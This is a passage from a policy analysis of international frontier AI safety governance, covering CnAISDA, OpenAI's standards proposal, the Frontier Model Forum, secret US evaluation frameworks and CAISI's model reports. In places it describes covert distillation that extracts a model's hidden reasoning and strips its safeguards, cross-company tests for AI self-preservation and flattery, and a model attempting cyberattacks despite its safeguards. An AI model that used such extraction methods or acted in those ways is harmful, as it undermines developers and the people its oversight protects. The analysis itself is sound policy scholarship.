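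Singer and colleagues wrote the fullest study of the association, based on dozens of interviews and published in June 2025. They found no sign that it had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. The British institute, by comparison, had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. The association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and it did not test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but it was unclear which part of the government had backed it.

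China still had something to contribute to a joint test. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy had all evaluated models, and some of these evaluations tested whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the evaluations was sometimes hard for outsiders to judge. Some of the people involved also take catastrophic risk very seriously. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing about AI.

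The association's founding text deals more directly with frontier safety than much of what the Network has published. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also asks standards organisations to work together. It puts the United Nations at the centre of consultations on governance, while the safety institutes share best practices. This would let China keep negotiating at the UN, as it has long preferred, and also gain access to the safety institutes' technical forum.

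It is less certain whether the government shares these concerns. Singer and colleagues think it supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. The name may reflect a similar balance, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

Other institutes can work with CnAISDA's members without admitting China to the Network. Singapore had already collaborated with the Beijing Academy on red teaming, and the British institute had approached Chinese organisations. American involvement is harder, because the United States has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

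At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2026, China announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 member countries include Brazil and Russia. It has almost three times as many members as the Network, though size does not by itself provide the expertise to test a frontier model.

### OpenAI's plan to set standards through the institutes

The Network was designed to improve measurement, but OpenAI wants the institutes in it to have a larger role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed a US-led forum on AI standards in the *Financial Times* in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would also analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. That access would have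 given governments a strong reason to join.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the proposal of 21 September, concentrates on the standards themselves, which would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors, among other things. National industry bodies would help to set them alongside CAISI. OpenAI also wants developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics to have a say.

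Constantin lists three areas that the standards could cover. The first is measuring progress towards self-improving AI, including how much of the research inside a company happens without people. The second is human oversight, such as which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is a common system for classifying, tracking and reporting incidents, with agreed levels of severity. An OpenAI official told Curi that this system should apply to incidents both in testing and in the real world.

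These subjects go well beyond the July guide. An evaluator can run a benchmark on a model from outside, but only the developer knows how much of its research is done by AI. Governments would therefore need companies to share internal records, or they would need inspectors with access to those records. Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start, since countries can agree on severity levels without agreeing on how to test a model.

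The institutes that OpenAI named are not quite the same as the Network's members:

| | Signed the Seoul Statement | Member of the Network | Named by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | As leader |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes |
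| India | No | No | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |

The European Union's absence from the network is odd, because its AI Office enforces the most detailed law on general-purpose models. Adding India would bring in the world's most populous country. CnAISDA is also missing, although it describes itself as China's equivalent of the member institutes.

OpenAI said that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. It cited aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards while keeping their national authority. But China belongs to the main international bodies in both fields, so the comparison supports including China more than excluding it.

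OpenAI's case to Washington was also much less neutral. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* that the company argued the United States was well placed to lead because of its AI industry and its position in finance, trade and defence. It added that whoever drove realistic cooperation might determine how widely their AI was adopted by other countries. This is a reasonable way to persuade an administration worried about losing to China, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to see the standards as a way to sell American AI.

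CAISI's mandate adds to the difficulty. NIST says CAISI's tasks include representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI could still run a fair technical process, as the American secretariat of SC 42 is supposed to do. But in SC 42, other countries can vote, and they can appeal if they think the process is unfair. OpenAI's plan would need similar safeguards for other countries to trust it.

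Yildirim doubted that China would accept a framework built around American rules. President Xi Jinping had said at the Shanghai conference that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. Yildirim was also unsure whether other governments would want American leadership after the Trump administration's approach to trade had alienated longtime allies.

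OpenAI's plan could still connect with the separate US-China talks on notifying each other of AI incidents. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described those talks as tentative outreach that might lead to a hotline. A hotline works only if both sides roughly agree on which incidents justify a call, and OpenAI's common severity levels would help with that only if China had also agreed to them.

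## How an industry forum sets frontier safety practice

AI companies were writing safety rules for frontier models before most governments had a laboratory that could test them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley summit. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members, all of them American, in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

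### Members, money and whether a Chinese company could join

The Forum is a non-profit with the American tax status of a business association. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for it and a board of their representatives oversees the executive director. Judging by the job titles in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, four of the six board members worked in policy or external affairs. In *Our purpose*, the founders promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds, but the Forum's later description of its governance includes only the director and the board of company representatives.

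The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. The British institute's £50 million budget is many times larger, although the Forum can call on its members' safety experts.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A model counts as frontier here if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can qualify even if it is some way behind the leaders. The Forum's *Membership* also requires members to publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. Members must also support outside research and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

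No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, but these criteria don't rule one out. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers could probably meet the capability condition. The safety conditions would be harder to meet for a company that had not published its guidelines.

The biggest obstacle to a Chinese company joining is probably that members use the Forum to exchange confidential warnings, including warnings about Chinese competitors copying their models. A Chinese company could in principle join without signing the separate agreement that covers these exchanges, but every current member has signed it. Meserole has also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. Export controls would be a much more serious problem if one of the companies were Chinese.

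### What the Forum's papers ask a developer to do

The Frontier Model Forum has five workstreams: biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. Those words fairly describe the field, and they suggest that the Forum does not regard those briefs as settled rules.

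Four of the technical reports, published between April and August 2025, explain how to put a safety framework into practice. The first covers capability assessments, which test whether a model could pose significant risks. The others cover risk taxonomies and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessments. A fifth report, on managing cyber risks, followed in February 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum introduced the series with an outline of what a framework should contain. Under this outline, for example, a developer whose new model gives good advice on growing viruses should already have identified biological weapons as a risk and set a threshold for adding safeguards. It should then test the model rigorously against that threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer should add several layers of protection, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how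 people use it. It should also check that these protections work against sophisticated attackers, and have a governance process that includes third-party assessment.

The outline gives the company a sensible order of work but, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets it choose the test and decide how much help with a virus is too much. It also does not specify how many attackers should try to break the safeguards, or what should happen if an outside assessor disagrees with the company.

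The Forum has gone further on biology than on most subjects. In March 2025 it proposed three tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests: information for the public, for trusted experts only, and for the company to keep private. Two months later it described an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold. According to the annual report, this is the point at which a model's biological abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A company could therefore agree that its model had reached the threshold and respond only with more tests.

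The Forum has also helped fund tests that many developers can share. Its founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them with photographs or microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, which makes their results easier to compare, but each company still decides which score should stop a release.

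### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of each:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data
- threats, such as who is trying to gain access to a model and how
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously

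If one company discovers a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, those rivals benefit from hearing about it quickly. But the company's lawyers may worry about antitrust law, and its managers may not want competitors to learn about a weakness in its model. The Forum offers a confidential channel and legal terms that address both concerns.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, and mentioned collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

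This is good evidence that the channel is in use, but weak evidence of how much it has improved safety. The Forum did not report how many warnings members had exchanged, how quickly, or how many had led to a fix. Neither of its examples involved a company telling rivals that its own model had acquired a dangerous ability. The Forum has good reason to withhold details, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but outsiders cannot verify the results.

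The agreement also does not replace reporting to a government. In its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum argued that these are separate tools and that confusing them could produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. This seems right, because companies are most likely to volunteer information that helps them all, such as a new jailbreak, while a regulator also needs to know about failures that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

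### Copying a model without its safeguards

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. Companies often distill their own models, for instance to make a version small enough to run on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about people who distill someone else's model, usually covertly and often in breach of the developer's terms.

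The copier typically sees only the teacher's answers. It sends the teacher many carefully chosen questions and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that reveal the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable, so companies usually hide most of that reasoning from users. The copier can try to extract it indirectly, for example by asking the teacher to criticise a sample piece of reasoning or to explain how it graded another model's work.

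The safety concern is that a student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A student trained on a strong coding model might learn to find flaws in software but not to refuse requests for help exploiting them. If its developer then releases it openly, anyone can use it to find and exploit flaws.

Detection is difficult because each of these techniques also has innocent uses. The Forum wrote the brief to raise awareness and did not recommend specific steps to developers. But three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now share information through the Forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. US authorities estimate that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in revenue.

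The companies' commercial interests only partly overlap with public safety here. A competitor that copies a model and adds good safeguards of its own harms the original developer's business without necessarily making anyone less safe. A safety standard would need to separate this case from dangerous copying, but the Forum's distinction between authorised and adversarial distillation does not, because it depends largely on permission.

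### From company policies to law

Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Other developers then wrote their own safety frameworks, and governments built on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, observe that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

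| Step | What it takes from industry practice | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The idea of a safety framework | A public promise by 16 companies to publish one |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Frameworks, model evaluations and risk thresholds | Reports to the EU's AI Office and, with exceptions, independent evaluation |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks | A legal duty to follow them, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
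| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Published frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

The Seoul commitments had the widest reach, because their signatories included China's Zhipu AI. They were also the weakest step, since a company that broke them faced only embarrassment. The Forum lists 12 frameworks, none of them from a Chinese company.

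The EU code is also voluntary, but it requires developers that sign it to send the AI Office their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, so officials can examine them. A company writing a framework for its own use could keep those reasons to itself.

California's law allows the state to penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. The developer must also explain how it takes account of national and international standards and the best practices the industry agrees on. This could give the Forum's papers some legal weight, because a company could cite them as evidence of what the industry considers good practice. New York's law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

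Neither the code nor the two state laws sets a specific level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A developer in California could publish lenient thresholds, follow them and comply with the law. The laws have made it much harder for a large company to have no policy or ignore its own, but they have done little to settle what a good policy is.

The companies are now adapting their frameworks to the laws in turn. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said that its framework responded to California's requirements, and it also cited the EU code. OpenAI said that national and international risk management standards would inform later versions. A good standard for frontier models from SC 42 or a national committee could therefore reach companies through their existing policies.

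### Does the Forum set standards?

Having a safety framework, whatever it contains, is already a de facto standard among leading developers outside China. The Forum's list of 12 companies includes six non-members, among them xAI, Nvidia, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, so the practice has spread well beyond the Forum.

It is less clear that the Forum caused this. It published its brief on the components of a framework in November 2024, more than a year after Anthropic announced its policy and about six months after the Seoul summit, and its technical reports came later still. The Forum seems mainly to have written down and refined what companies were already doing, which is how many standards begin. It therefore deserves only part of the credit for the adoption of these practices.

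The frameworks still differ too much in their details to count as a de facto standard, and agreement would matter most on thresholds. The biosafety threshold may become a de facto standard if companies start to interpret it the same way.

Some members evidently want more than the Forum provides. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies have discussed creating a standards body for the AI industry, so they probably don't think the Forum already serves as one.

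The Forum's work could still become a formal standard through the INCITS project on frontier AI, which is open to government, academia and civil society as well as industry. ANSI chose Meserole to moderate a session on the subject at its July 2026 summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Going through INCITS would leave the Forum with considerable influence over the text, but people outside the companies could object to it.

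### Industry capture and the companies' knowledge

Critics worry that the largest companies will write rules that suit themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading developers to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from governments. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, replied that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He also objected that the companies would all come from one country. Gomez runs a smaller competitor and so has an interest in the outcome, but his description fits the Forum's membership.

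Capture can occur even when six companies sincerely agree on good practice, because they may still overlook risks that would be expensive to address or choose tests that only a very large company can afford. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that the testimony would not advocate specific policies. But in the same testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones. Meserole may well be right that this would be faster, but it would also keep more of the sharing in a channel that the companies control.

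The Forum lacks a regulator's power to make members follow its papers. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made a similar criticism of Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Tabassi said the plan would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies make firm, public commitments.

The best defence of the Forum is that only developers know much of what a standard needs to cover. They have the unreleased models, see how people try to misuse the released ones, and know which safeguards failed. A committee without them would probably write rules that were out of date or impossible to follow.

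This argument supports including developers, but not letting them decide alone. Their engineers can explain how often a safeguard fails, but the public has at least as strong a claim to decide how many failures are acceptable. The companies also have some control over how much outsiders can learn. Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised editorial independence. In negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the talks. Their concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but information about a model's risks can also be a trade secret.

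### The testing agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI abandoned

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety evaluations on the other's released models, looking for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic's tests included checks for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to support misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that the results revealed some flaws in both companies' models and ways to improve later tests. Both companies published their findings.

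In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic neared a more formal agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding contract, each company would have tested the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and dangers through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. Neither would have kept the other's data, and the contract would have excluded unreleased models.

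Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the plan for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. A company that kept selling a model after a rival had documented a danger could face greater legal liability if someone was harmed. A tester could also use the answers it collected to distill the other company's model, although the promise not to keep data would have reduced that risk.

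Without knowing why the talks failed, we can't conclude that such agreements cannot work, especially since the companies had done a version of this before. But the terms were modest. They covered only models that the public could already use, so the tests would have come too late to prevent a dangerous release. If two companies that both say they take catastrophic risk seriously could not complete that agreement, voluntary testing of unreleased models will probably be harder to arrange.

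OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

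Euronews reported in *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) that by December the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. A common standard would have to resolve both disagreements, and slowing down would be expensive for whichever company had to do it first.

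## Secrecy as a reason for closed evaluation

Publishing some safety tests would help attackers. This is why the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks in confidence, and why Canada's institute, which advocates openness, would still withhold some test data. If many important tests are like this, allied governments have a reason, independent of rivalry with China, to keep frontier standards among themselves.

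Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, spreads or might spread. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Bostrom's categories, several of which apply to AI tests. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to dangerous information that is already available.

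A single evaluation's questions and answers may contain dangerous data, its design may suggest a route to a weapon that an attacker had not considered, and its results may show the attacker which model to use.

### The argument for closed venues

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tests of a model's dangerous abilities contain or reveal dangerous knowledge.
2. A committee open to every country cannot keep that knowledge secret.
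3. A useful safety standard for frontier models needs those tests.
4. Such standards therefore belong in closed venues.

The first premise is true of some tests, but fewer than one might expect. The Network used no secret tasks in its pilot or its cybersecurity exercise. Nuclear weapons are different because governments classify much of the knowledge a good test would draw on.

The second premise is also true. An ISO/IEC enquiry draft goes to every national body, and anyone can buy the finished standard. The rule against discussing what others said in meetings protects frank debate, but it would not stop a government from copying a dangerous document.

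The need for secrecy also counts against most exclusive groups. The Network's ten members have different secrecy laws, and the United States has its closest intelligence-sharing arrangement with only three of them: Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A group that could safely exchange classified tests would probably be much smaller than the Network.

The third premise is the weakest, because a standard doesn't have to contain the test questions. An examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping next year's paper locked away. An AI evaluation divides up in a similar way:

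| Part of the evaluation | What an attacker could learn from it | Who could reasonably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Usually little, unless it explains how to defeat safeguards | Everyone, with a few exceptions |
| Reporting format | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| Threshold | How much ability a government will tolerate | Everyone, in most cases |
| Test items and answers | Possibly how to carry out the dangerous task | The evaluators who need them |
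| Results | Which model helps, and with which steps | Everyone for the overall finding, trusted experts for the details |

### A biological test, part by part

To test whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, a laboratory could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well they do on harmless substitute tasks. The difference in their results is the model's uplift.

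The laboratory could publish this method without helping anyone to grow a virus. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. The reporting format is equally harmless to publish. It might require the number of participants, the time they had, whether the model's safeguards were on and how uncertain the result was. The threshold could be a simple ratio. For example, the developer might have to add safeguards if people with the model succeed twice as often as people without it.

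The tasks need more care, because a list of the steps that novices found difficult, or a result broken down by step, would show an attacker where to concentrate. The laboratory could announce that the model had doubled the success rate and give the breakdown only to trusted experts, much as the Forum's three tiers for reporting biological results would allow.

Secret tasks create a problem for a common standard. Two laboratories could follow the same public method and still get scores that mean different things if one wrote harder tasks than the other. They would need a way to compare the difficulty of tasks they cannot show each other.

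A technique that the American and British institutes already use could help. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and combined results from several benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical approach used in school testing to estimate the test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the scale that CAISI (2026) published, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

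If two laboratories also gave every model some of the same public tasks, they could use the results to put their secret tasks on one scale. The scale would be less precise if there were few public tasks. Kimi K3's score, for example, had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Public tasks that tested one skill would also be little help in comparing secret tasks that tested another.

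A second reason for evaluators to hide their questions is that a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. This applies even to questions that pose no information hazard, and it is a reason to keep them from developers in allied countries as well as from China. It is not a reason to hide the method or the threshold.

The information hazard argument therefore justifies keeping the test questions and a few methods, such as new ways of getting past safeguards, within a closed group, but it doesn't justify writing the whole standard there. A universal body could set the general testing method and the reporting format while national laboratories kept their own test questions. Governments could discuss much of that method and format even with China.

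### How classified nuclear knowledge became a safeguard

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, have shown that closed work can produce something that companies not involved in it can use. In 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects with Anthropic's Claude models into harmless and concerning ones.

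The NNSA and Anthropic could not pool all they knew, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. From this work they compiled a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine, and they wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.

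Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and generated artificial conversations to test it. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process. Neither side had to hand over the material it was protecting.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. The test used a little more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, so the finding of no false alarms is based on roughly 80 harmless prompts.

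Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for testing a system that monitors real traffic. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100 would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. If there were 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations for every dangerous one, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic used it on real conversations, flagging some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real use, so it is hard to tell how much better or worse the classifier performs there.

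Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A developer in France or China would be unlikely to get the same help from an American weapons agency, but both countries have nuclear weapons experts who could compile their own lists of warning signs. A public standard could require every developer to have such a classifier and to report its error rates in the same way, without any government revealing its list.

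### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The United States has kept much more than test questions secret. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model posed grave cyber risks.

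Much of the order deals with protecting government computers. Section 3, on new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create two things.

The first is a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and military officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

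The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A company developing a new model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before the model spreads further.

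The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release, so the government could see a model well over a month before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies must consult its parent, NIST, about the arrangements as a whole, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about the threshold. The omission of CAISI is striking because it already had a way of working with the security agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI's TRAINS taskforce brings together experts from the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, to test models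 for national security risks.

The classified benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, not biological or nuclear ones. There are still good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret. Publishing a test that uses an unknown flaw in popular software would help attackers until somebody fixed the flaw, and publishing the NSA's own tests might reveal how it breaks into foreign networks. But other serious cyber tests are already public, including ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University test that produced Kimi K3's overall score. It uses known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome.

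### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework by its deadline, but it did not publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official replied that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

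Some of the framework's contents soon leaked. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment where only some government employees could access it, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, because an early version may behave differently from the public one.

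Little of this looks like an information hazard. An exact description of how the government protects a model might help a thief, but the government could remove that part and publish the rest. Rules on limited access and detailed logs would be useful to other governments that want to review models safely. In August a group of senators including Adam Schiff asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their request suggests a simple way to separate public from secret material.

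On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms and the legal authority. It did not ask for the classified tests. Ten days later the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records, according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court.

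On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The organisation argued that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies could release their products. It also wanted the court to speed up the request because, it said, new models were already going through the secret review (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026).

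Pressure to publish the framework came from the political left and right. On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the president to release it. Semafor reported that the White House had shown it only to selected technology companies.

The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything. The pages revealed little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said on 15 September that the parties expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

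### The limits on CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

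Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Budd also praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

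The pause turned out to be partial or short. On 23 July CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3, and CAISI has also reported on two models from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI. The Kimi K3 report contains a good deal of detail:

- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.
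- It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.
- In the ExploitBench tasks, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.
- Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The last finding is an attention hazard because criminals can learn from it that the model will try to help them. The institutes published it four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. They must have thought the warning would help defenders more than attackers. They also kept some of their benchmarks private, so the report is a good example of publishing results without releasing all of the test items.

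Since June, CAISI has publicly assessed only Chinese models, although its reports include American models for comparison. If the pause was meant to avoid information hazards, this pattern is odd, because a report on a dangerous Chinese model can help attackers just as much as a report on an American one. A wish to expose a competitor's weaknesses explains the pattern better, although companies may also have shared their unreleased models only on condition of confidentiality.

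In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna (2026) also criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. CAISI therefore changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its job, according to its NIST page, is to lead "unclassified evaluations", which leaves the classified ones to others. It still produces public guidance, including the draft on uplift and a set of practices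 for responding to incidents during training and testing.

### Who checks the NSA?

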